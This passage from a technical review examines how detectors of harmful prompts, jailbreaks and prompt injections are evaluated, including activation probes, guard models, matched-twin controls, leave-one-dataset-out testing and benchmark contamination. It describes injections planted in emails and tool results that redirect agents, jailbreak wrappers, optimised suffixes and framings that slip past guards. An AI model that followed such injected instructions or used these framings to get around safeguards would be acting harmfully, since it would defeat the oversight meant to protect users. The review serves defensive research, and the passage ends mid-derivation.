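Changing the probe's design didn't solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on the datasets they were trained on and poorly on AdvBench when they hadn't been trained on it. Accuracy on cleaned prompts stayed at about 23% to 30% when the researchers replaced the original classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. By contrast, when the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on each of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently recognise most plain harmful requests, but the probes could separate their training data without using that ability. The researchers didn't ask the models about the cleaned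 prompts or XSTest, so these results don't show that the models would have handled those better.

### Wrong ranking or wrong threshold?

One objection to all of these results is that they measure accuracy at a single fixed threshold. If a new dataset lowers every score by the same amount, the probe may miss every attack even though it still ranks all the attacks above all the harmless prompts. Changing the threshold would fix this problem, but it can't fix a probe that ranks prompts wrongly.

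The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions shows how little the accuracies reveal about ranking. It flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench. These two figures give one point on the ROC curve, and the curve can never fall as the false-positive rate rises. Without ties, the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly must therefore lie between these limits:

lowest = (1 − 0.054) × 0.005 ≈ 0.005

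highest = 0.054 × 0.005 + (1 − 0.054) × 1 ≈ 0.946

So the same accuracies could come from a probe that ranks almost every pair wrongly or from one with a fairly high AUROC.

Even if the objection holds, the probe would be useless to a developer who can't accept a false-positive rate above 5.4% on Dolly, whatever its AUROC. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of flags, so at any false-positive rate up to 5.4%, the probe catches at most 0.5% of HarmBench prompts.

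Similarly, a probe that flags 99% of the original prompts and 76% of the cleaned versions might still score nearly every original higher than its cleaned version. An AUROC for the originals against the cleaned versions would show whether it does.

### Comparing harmless prompts with harmless prompts

A simple control can reveal whether a detector responds to the source of a prompt. The evaluator takes two collections of harmless prompts, labels one of them as "attacks", and calculates the AUROC. Neither collection contains harmful prompts, so a detector that responds only to harm should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A value far from 0.5 in either direction means that the detector's output depends on something else that differs between the collections.

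Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, applied this control to two probes on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. One probe read an early layer and the other a middle layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how well each probe separated JailbreakBench's harmful requests from the harmless counterparts that the benchmark's developers wrote.

| Comparison | Early-layer probe, AUROC | Middle-layer probe, AUROC |
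|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless requests in JailbreakBench | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two collections of harmless prompts | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is largely a topic detector. If they had tested it only on harmful prompts from one source and harmless prompts from another, it might well have looked like a good harm detector.

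The middle-layer probe also responded to which collection a prompt came from, scoring 0.792, but that doesn't invalidate its 0.933 on harm. A probe can respond to both, and the harm comparison used prompts on similar topics. The control is most useful as a warning about tests that mix sources. It doesn't provide a number to subtract from the AUROC.

The same control would help test a claim in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, which found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become reliably separable in a model's early layers. The paper takes this as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it reads the input. But early layers are close to the raw words, and most of the jailbreaks were role-plays and instructions to ignore safety rules, which have a recognisable vocabulary. The separation may therefore reflect wording rather than intent, especially since TaskTracker's first-layer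 probe did poorly once the clean and attacked passages had similar wording.

The harmless collections should differ from each other in roughly the way that the test's harmful and harmless sets differ, for example in source and format. Two random halves of Dolly would not show whether a detector responds to such differences, because almost any detector would score about 0.5 on them.

### The same score with a different harmless set

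Changing only the harmless prompts can greatly change a detector's test results. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a score based on entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is low when the model gives one token most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. The researchers estimated entropy at each position in a prompt from an intermediate layer, then measured whether it tended to rise or fall over the prompt.

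One version of the score is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between entropy and position. It is 1 if the entropy rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and near 0 if there is no trend. On Llama-3.1-8B, a falling trend counts as a sign of harm. The table shows the AUROC with three harmful datasets and three harmless ones.

| Harmful set | UltraChat as harmless set | WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
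|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.793 | 0.858 | 0.443 |
| HarmBench | 0.773 | 0.835 | 0.388 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.713 | 0.816 | 0.223 |

UltraChat consists mainly of routine requests to an assistant. When JailbreakBench's harmless prompts replaced it, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for all three harmful sets, so the detector tended to score the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

A second version of the score, monotonicity, is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. It had the highest AUROC on Llama in the main tests, but it fell even further when the test prompts changed. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.941 with UltraChat and WildJailbreak, and 0.348 with JailbreakBench. The same change lowered the average from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma-7B.

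Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether its meaning is harmful. They describe it as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts, not an absolute detector of malicious content. Their harmful datasets contain plain requests, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreak techniques.

Some of JailbreakBench's harmless labels are debatable. For example, many people would call "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials" a request for a phishing email. Other prompts with this label are clearly harmless, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Bad labels alone can't explain an AUROC as low as 0.223, because a score that responded only to harm should give about 0.5 even if every "harmless" prompt were really harmful.

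WildJailbreak's harmless prompts were easier to separate from harmful ones than UltraChat's were, which is surprising because some of them may resemble attacks. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) notes that the dataset contains plain and attack-styled versions of both harmful and harmless requests. However, the difficulty of a harmless prompt depends on the harmful prompts it is tested against, and a possible reason for the result is that the harmful prompts in this test were plain. If many of the harmless ones were in attack form, the two classes would still have differed in form, but in the opposite direction from usual.

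### Matched twins

The closest control for a harmful prompt is a harmless one that is identical except for the harmful part. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built such pairs to test probes that detect prompt injection. Injection is related to jailbreaks and harmful requests but differs from both. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection if it asks an AI agent to do something other than what its user requested, even if the request would be harmless coming from the user.

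The study used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. An agent works through a task in several steps and reads emails, files or web pages, some of which contain an attacker's instructions (an injection). In the standard evaluation, the positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same conversations. The two classes therefore also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

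Kale and Vishwanath first showed that a classifier could pass this evaluation without any information about the text's content. Given only four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three giving lengths of text, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same point in a run of the same task without the injection, and the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

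They also tested standard probes on six models, using several kinds of matched cases, and trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold of 0.5, for applications included in the probes' training data.

| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched cases |
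|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin: same moment without the injection | no | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike: the attack's formatting around a harmless notice | no | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | no | 90% | 33% |
| Attacker's request without the formatting | yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probes did detect something about the injections. Their median AUROC for separating attacks from their clean twins was 0.87, well above chance but much lower than their 0.99 in the standard evaluation. The new probes reached 0.98 against twins. This improvement wasn't visible in the standard evaluation because both kinds of probe scored nearly 1.00 there.

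Each matched case tests only the shortcut it controls for. Adding clean twins to the training data greatly reduced false alarms on twins but barely changed those on look-alikes. Adding look-alikes reduced false alarms much more on look-alikes than on twins. Even probes trained with both flagged a median of 49% of harmless notices when these appeared in attack formats absent from the training look-alikes.

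A strict threshold can also hide a shortcut. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal text in the training applications, the share of look-alikes flagged by the standard probe fell from 98% to 22%. The shortcut may therefore do less harm in practice than it does at the default threshold. Removing the shortcut doesn't always improve detection. In applications new to both probes, with a threshold based on each application's own traffic, the standard probe flagged 87% of successful attacks and the new one flagged 74%.

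The prompt to pair with a jailbreak depends on what the detector is meant to find. If it is meant to find harmful requests, the paired prompt should keep the jailbreak wrapper and replace the request with a harmless one, so that a role-play asking for a bomb recipe becomes the same role-play asking for a bread recipe. If it is meant to find attempted jailbreaks, the paired prompt should keep the request and remove the wrapper. Luo and colleagues' set of plain and wrapped requests allows both kinds of comparison.

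### Shortcuts in the harmful prompts

Harmful prompts that are too similar to one another can give a detector a shortcut. Tehabsim and colleagues found this problem in a published set of attacks made with SAA, a method that adds an optimised suffix to a request. The prompts had different suffixes but the same underlying request. A detector could catch them all by recognising that request, so its detection rate would be weak evidence of how well it handles SAA attacks in general.

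The researchers built a replacement set of 850 attacks, each with a different request. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, two collections of harmful instructions, and combined each with the original SAA template and a suffix. They also tested the requests without the suffixes. If a detector flags requests equally often with and without the suffixes, that is evidence that it detects harmful requests, but not that it recognises the attack method.

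### Building the test set

These studies suggest a procedure for building a test that exposes the most common shortcuts.

1. Start with ordinary traffic: harmless prompts like the ones the detector will receive in use. Tehabsim and colleagues used Dolly as a curated set and two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. They removed duplicates, as well as any Dolly prompts that were already in the detector's reference set.
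2. Add hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic, wording or form. Include more than one kind, because a detector may handle alarming words well and still flag every role-play.
3. Write matched twins for a sample of the attacks and change only what the detector is supposed to notice. A person should read the twins, since an automatic rewrite can leave harm in or produce nonsense. Report the AUROC for attacks against twins as well as the share of twins flagged.
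4. Compare two harmless collections. If the AUROC is far from 0.5, a high score on harmful and harmless prompts from different sources is weak evidence of harm detection.
5. Train a text-only baseline, such as naive Bayes on word counts, with the same training data and test it on the same prompts. If it comes close to the detector, the test is too easy to show what the detector adds, although a fair comparison also needs equal false-positive rates.

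Several public datasets can supply the hard negatives. The results in the table come from different detectors, so they don't show which set is hardest.

| Dataset | Why its harmless prompts are difficult | A reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Alarming words used innocently | 40% to 80% for Wang and colleagues' probes |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | Similar topics to the harmful half | 26% for Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe |
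| OR-Bench | Harmless requests that models tend to refuse | 15% for the same probe |
| WildGuardTest, attack-styled harmless prompts | Harmless requests in the form of an attack | 24% for SusFactor |

The false-positive rate should count only the detector's own flags. Alotaibi and Ahmed also report "false refusals", which include harmless prompts that the underlying model declined to answer. With a guard model in place, 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts went unanswered, but Vicuna refused 8% even without a safeguard.

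A test made only of hard negatives, by contrast, understates how well a detector would do on ordinary traffic. Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the collapse of their entropy score on JailbreakBench does not imply more false positives in typical use, where most harmless prompts are routine requests. The argument is reasonable, but confirming it requires a measured false-positive rate on such requests, which their AUROC against UltraChat doesn't provide.

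The middle-layer probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study shows how large the difference can be. At a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions, it blocked 1.8% of prompts from that collection and 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. If a share h of harmless traffic resembles the JailbreakBench prompts and the rest resembles the general instructions, the overall rate is

FPR = (1 − h) × 1.8% + h × 26%

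The overall false-positive rate is then about 2.3% if h is 2%, and about 4.2% if h is 10%. Both are far below the 26% that testing on JailbreakBench alone would give. But a developer who saw only the 2.3% wouldn't know that the probe blocks about one in four harmless prompts on sensitive topics, and a hospital worker asking about medical waste may send many of those. Developers therefore need both false-positive rates and an estimate of h from the service's own traffic.

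## Separating training data from test data

Even well-chosen test prompts can inflate a detector's scores if its training data contained them or close variants. Researchers therefore split their data and keep one part for testing. The strength of the test depends on what the two parts still have in common. The table lists five ways to split the data, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Split by | What stays on one side of the split | Leak it closes | What training and test data may still share |
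|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Each single row | Testing on the training rows themselves | Copies, techniques and sources |
| Groups of near-duplicates | A prompt with all its copies and variants | Recognising a reworded or disguised copy | Techniques and sources |
| Attack families | All jailbreaks made by one technique | Recognising a known technique | Sources, with their typical format and topics |
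| Whole datasets | Every prompt from one source | Recognising a source's format or topics | Techniques that several datasets contain |
| Dates | Everything first written after a cut-off date | Training on attacks from the future | Older techniques that are still in use |

### Copies, variants and attack families

For a random split, the researcher shuffles the prompts and sets aside, say, 20% for testing. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into several parts, often five, and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. With either method, the detector may score well simply by recognising versions of requests it saw in training. Suppose the data contain five versions of every request, such as the plain text, a translation and three jailbreaks. For any version in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2⁴,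 or 99.8%.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guard model for Russian and English. Of its 464,092 training rows, 47,421 were made by automatically disguising other rows, for example by replacing letters with symbols or simulating the wrong keyboard layout. Another 19,398 put harmful requests into ready-made jailbreak templates. If these rows were split at random, many test prompts would be closely related to prompts in the training set.

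The solution is to group each prompt with its copies and variants, then assign whole groups to training or testing. A hash function, which gives identical texts the same code, finds exact copies. MinHash finds near-copies by estimating how many short runs of words or characters two texts share. Neither method reliably finds translations, so researchers should also record which original each variant came from.

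It is hard to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates. When Oblakov and colleagues removed training rows that resembled their test sets, they replaced a rule based on runs of four characters because it eliminated 92% to 96% of the candidate rows. A strict rule for near matches also removed too many harmless prompts on the same topics as harmful ones. Matched twins are near-duplicates by design, so keeping both twins in the training set or both in the test set avoids a leak without discarding them.

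Jailbreak prompts may need to be grouped by both request and wrapper, because many combine the two. For example, 100 requests in five wrappers each make 500 prompts. Holding out 20 requests still leaves all five wrappers in the training data, and holding out one wrapper still leaves all 100 requests. To test the detector on new requests in a new wrapper, the researcher can test on the 20 prompts that combine a held-out request with the held-out wrapper, train on the 320 that contain neither, and discard the other 160.

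A split by attack family holds out every prompt made with one technique. A detector might train on role-plays and GCG suffixes, with PAIR attacks only in the test set. This measures how well the detector handles an unfamiliar technique, but the test prompts may still come from the same source as the training prompts. According to Fomin, the TaskTracker evaluation had this limitation because it kept some attack types out of training but used the same underlying datasets for training and testing.

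### Leaving out whole datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes the shared source. For each dataset in turn, the researcher trains a detector on all the others and tests it on the one left out. In Fomin's notation, slightly simplified,

LODOᵢ = Metric( f₋ᵢ , Dᵢ )

where Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the detector trained on all the other datasets, and the metric can be accuracy, AUROC or another measure. The table shows an invented example with three datasets, each with one attack and one harmless prompt to keep the arithmetic short.

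| Dataset left out for testing | Datasets used for training | Attack's score | Harmless prompt's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-plays | Emails, code | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Emails | Role-plays, code | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Code | Role-plays, emails | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |

The procedure produces three detectors, but a developer would normally deploy a different one, trained on all three datasets. LODO estimates how well the training method, rather than the deployed detector, works on prompts from a new source.

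LODO is an established method in other areas of machine learning. Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, applied it to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones included ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. Two of the password datasets, Mosscap and the much smaller Gandalf, were so alike that Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out. The main detector was an activation probe that used logistic regression.

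With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUROC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The table shows the results for all four models, with the gap between the two scores in units of 0.01 AUROC.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
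| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The last gap should be about 16.9 points, going by the two AUROCs beside it, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

Using the datasets' official test sets didn't prevent inflated scores. The six official test sets together gave an AUROC of 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data. Accuracy was lower under LODO, but the size of the drop varied by dataset. Among public collections that mix attacks with harmless prompts, SafeGuard had the smallest drop, 1.2 points (97.9% to 96.7%), and jayavibhav had the largest, 25.4 points (94.5% to 69.1%). These comparisons are approximate because the official test sets and the LODO tests used different prompts from each dataset.

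The averages also hide large differences between similar datasets and between models. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain mainly plain harmful requests, yet under LODO the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. The Llama probe also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The cross-validated AUROCs were nearly the same, so neither result could have been predicted from them.

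### Can a probe tell where a prompt came from?

To investigate the gap, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once and each of which ideally represents one concept. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

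In this benchmark, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A detector that used only each prompt's source, and always gave the more common label for that source, would be right on about 90% of the prompts. However, the classifier's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the source, but not that the probe relies on it.

Fomin then looked for features that might act as shortcuts. For a probe trained on SAE features, let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

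rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

If a feature's weight is normally 2.0 but drops to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.2. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 counted as shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%).

The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it was 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also rose with the number of features examined, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

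A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Six of the 14 shortcut features on Llama depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the benchmark. A feature that correctly detects such attempts could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out, because the remaining data give the probe few examples to learn from. Removing all 14 features lowered the mean AUROC only from 0.867 to 0.866 on the datasets that contain both classes. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

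Nor did any of seven standard remedies close it. The table shows how each changed average performance under LODO.

| Remedy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
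| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

These changes are all small, though they appear to be measured in accuracy and so can't be subtracted directly from a gap in AUROC. Fomin also tried only a limited range of settings for each remedy.

Accuracy changed much more on some datasets than it did on average. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference on average. These results suggest that information about a prompt's source partly overlaps with information about whether it is malicious, so removing one damages the other.

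### How much of the gap is real?

The benchmark's many single-class datasets may make it easy for detectors to score well through shortcuts, but they can't fully explain the gap in accuracy. The jayavibhav dataset is almost evenly divided between attacks and harmless prompts, and it had the largest drop. Across five datasets that contain both classes, Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points, weighted by dataset size.

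That calculation leaves out a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Including it raises the average to 41.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. BIPIA would need a gap of about 91 points to raise the average that much, but the main probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, so the gap on BIPIA can't exceed 37 points. The probes in the two analyses may have been trained on different data. For example, those behind the 41.1-point average may have been trained only on mixed datasets.

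A more technical objection is that LODO compares scores from differently trained probes. A single-class dataset has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets and calculated one AUROC. In the invented example with three datasets, each probe ranks its own test prompts perfectly. When the scores are pooled, the three attacks and three harmless prompts form nine pairs. The attack scores higher in only seven of them, because the attacks with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 are both below the harmless prompt with a score of 0.70, so the pooled AUROC is 0.78.

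Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long known about such problems. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), Forman and Scholz warned that papers and software packages computed AUROC in incompatible ways. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling scores from separate test sets can make the AUROC estimate much too low. Averaging the AUROCs of the separate test sets removes this bias, but the average can be unreliable when the sets are small.

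*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes one cause. Holding out attacks leaves a smaller share of attacks in the training data. In Fomin's benchmark, the training data are about 41% malicious without Mosscap and 52% without Dolly. A probe trained on a smaller share of attacks tends to give lower scores, so Mosscap's attacks could score too low and Dolly's harmless prompts too high. Fomin reduced this effect by giving the two classes equal total weight in training, but the probes' scores could still differ in scale for other reasons.

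Pooling probably accounts for some of the gap, but it can't explain the failures on individual datasets. The main probe's AUROC was 0.655 on BIPIA and 0.994 on SafeGuard, and each figure comes from a single probe. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the drop on jayavibhav either, because choosing the best threshold for that dataset improved F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, by less than one point. The evidence for a substantial gap is therefore good, although the exact figure of 8.4 points is less certain.

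### When LODO is too kind or too harsh

LODO results also depend on which datasets the researcher includes. When two datasets are similar, leaving one out isn't much of a test because the other remains in training. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both absent from training. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Leaving out one dataset can be an easier test than leaving out an attack category, so the order of strength in the first table is only approximate.

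Duplicates can have the same effect. An audit of Fomin's benchmark found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, and all of these were harmless. The paper says LODO eliminates this leak, but it does so only if the researcher also removes the copies. If the same instruction appears in Dolly and OpenOrca, leaving out Dolly still leaves the instruction in the training data. The copies may have made the probe look slightly better at passing harmless prompts than it was.

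Choosing settings can also leak information. Fomin chose the layer and token position to read for each model by comparing LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets influenced the final design. On Llama, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations tried. A researcher can avoid this leak by choosing settings with a further split of the training datasets and using the held-out dataset only for the final test. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises using several validation sets to make such choices and, if necessary, more than one test dataset.

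LODO can underestimate a detector when the left-out dataset is the only source of an attack that the final detector would have trained on. A developer who plans to include Mosscap in the training data will learn little about password attacks from a probe trained without any. LODO can also underestimate a detector when the left-out dataset has a strange format that real users would never send. Fomin recommends choosing datasets with clearly different kinds of attack and formatting, and using the dataset-identity classifier to check how easy they are to tell apart.

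### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin of Zenity (2026) tested a way to improve probes on unfamiliar datasets. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of this instruction. The model didn't have to write the classification. The system discarded the instruction after the probe read the activations, so the reply to the user didn't change.

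The study used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing with 13 datasets, nine of which contained attacks. For each of these nine, it measured how well the probe separated the attacks from one shared set of harmless prompts. The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with a probe that had no added instruction.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 points | +0.6 | +3.2 |
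| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction improved the probe's results in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains came where the original probe was weak. On Llama, for example, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.809 to 0.911. Asking the model to sort inputs into the meaningless classes A and B worked about as well on average, so most of the gain seems to come from asking for any classification at all.

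The meaning of the classes mattered more at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised Llama's average detection rate from about 31% to 51%, while the A-or-B version lowered it to about 23%. With the malicious-or-benign instruction, the probe caught 94% of AdvBench prompts but only about 31% of the attacks in two prompt-injection datasets.

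This only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar data. On Llama, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, but David and Fomin don't report cross-validated results for the same probes, so the share of the gap that the instruction closed is unknown. The 0.898 isn't comparable with the earlier 0.912, because the new benchmark leaves out BIPIA, LLMail and InjecAgent, and the two studies calculated AUROC differently. The shared set of harmless prompts also doesn't fully solve the pooling problem. David and Fomin note that the probes' scores still differ in scale, so they rely on changes in AUROC rather than on its level.

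### Guard models and public benchmarks

Researchers can choose the training data for a probe they train themselves, but usually not for a guard model that someone else built. The guard model's developers may have trained it on the same benchmarks that researchers now use to test it, which is called contamination.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of overlap between training and test data by testing ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

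These figures are misleading because the two sets have very different proportions of harmless prompts. The study's counts imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let everything through would therefore have an accuracy of 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Its accuracy would be more than 30 points lower on the new prompts, even though it had learned nothing from either set.

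The detection rate on harmful prompts avoids this problem. The study doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but its other results limit it to a range. The ranges in the table allow for a guard passing anywhere from none to all ten of the harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection rate, public prompts | Detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
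| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop of more than 50 points is real, and so is a large drop for WildGuard, but LlamaGuard's apparent loss of 26 points mostly or entirely disappears. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also shows little or no drop, but it detected only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and failed to pass about a third of the harmless ones. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, but this puts too much weight on the size of the drop.

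#### Contamination or harder prompts?

The new prompts also used different kinds of attack. Most of the public attacks were well-known jailbreaks collected online, such as role-plays, while many of the new ones presented a request as academic research or corporate security work. Across all the guards, 87% of the prompts with a business framing got through, compared with about 45% of the jailbreaks from the public collections. A guard could do worse on the new prompts simply because it had never trained on this kind of attack.

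Some of the new prompts might not count as harmful under another definition. The study includes ten "boundary cases", such as "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" The guards let 88% of these through, which the study counts as missed attacks. In another example, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guard model designed to detect dangerous content should probably let that through. The annotators agreed closely about the labels, but the guards' developers may have defined harm differently.

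Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination and that the new prompts may favour attacks Young expected to work. The set is also small, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. That is far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but it matters for guards whose scores dropped only slightly.

A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in topic, technique and difficulty, and compare guards released before and after the public prompts appeared. If the new prompts are harder, both groups should score lower on them than on the public ones. If contamination is the cause, mainly the later guards should score lower.

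### Searching the training data

Developers can check for contamination directly because they have the training data. Oblakov and colleagues, who developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro, compared their training corpus with nearly all their test benchmarks. They counted a test item as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or shared a large proportion of its word sequences. Four benchmarks had substantial overlap. The researchers removed the overlapping items and recalculated the results.

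| Benchmark | Overlap with training data | Effect of removing overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Detection rate of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0, prompts | 21.3% | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval, attacks | 10.0% | Detection rate falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by 0.017 |

Test prompts are difficult to remove from training data in advance. The developers had already screened their data against Aegis-2.0, but a fifth of the benchmark's prompts still overlapped with the training data.

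The small changes in the last column suggest that verbatim copies didn't raise the scores by much, but they don't show that the original scores were fair. The guard missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so its detection rate would stay close to 0.999 almost regardless of which prompts were removed. The developers also took training data from the repository behind this benchmark, so the remaining 73% of the prompts may resemble training prompts even though the scan didn't flag them. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.999 isn't an independent estimate of how well the guard generalises.

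The scan also could not match texts across languages. An English benchmark that contains translations of the same Russian injections had a measured overlap of only 0.07%, although the guard had trained on some of the originals. A guard that works in both languages could score higher on the benchmark as a result.

Oblakov and colleagues were testing their own product, and nobody else can repeat their audit because they haven't released the training corpus. But the audit counts against some of their best results, which makes it more credible than one that found nothing. They also flagged a competitor, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, because its training data come partly from Aegis-2.0 and overlap with that benchmark's test prompts.

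When a guard's training data are private, outside researchers can rule out copied prompts by testing it only on prompts first written after its release. They need to check that these prompts aren't translations or light rewrites of older ones. They also need comparable older prompts for reference, since attacks change over time and a lower score on recent prompts could result from that change or from the guard having been trained on the older ones.

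## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

Much of the evidence so far is reported as AUROC. But a developer runs a detector at one threshold and wants to know how many attacks it will catch there without blocking many harmless prompts. A detector can have a high AUROC and still detect attacks very poorly at that threshold.

### From the ROC curve to ranked pairs

Let S₊ be the score of a random attack and S₋ the score of a random harmless prompt. At threshold t,

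TPR(t) = Pr(S₊ > t) and FPR(t) = Pr(S₋ > t)

The area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR), is

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

Lowering the threshold by a small amount dt raises the false-positive rate by g(t) dt, where g is the density of the harmless scores. Substituting this gives

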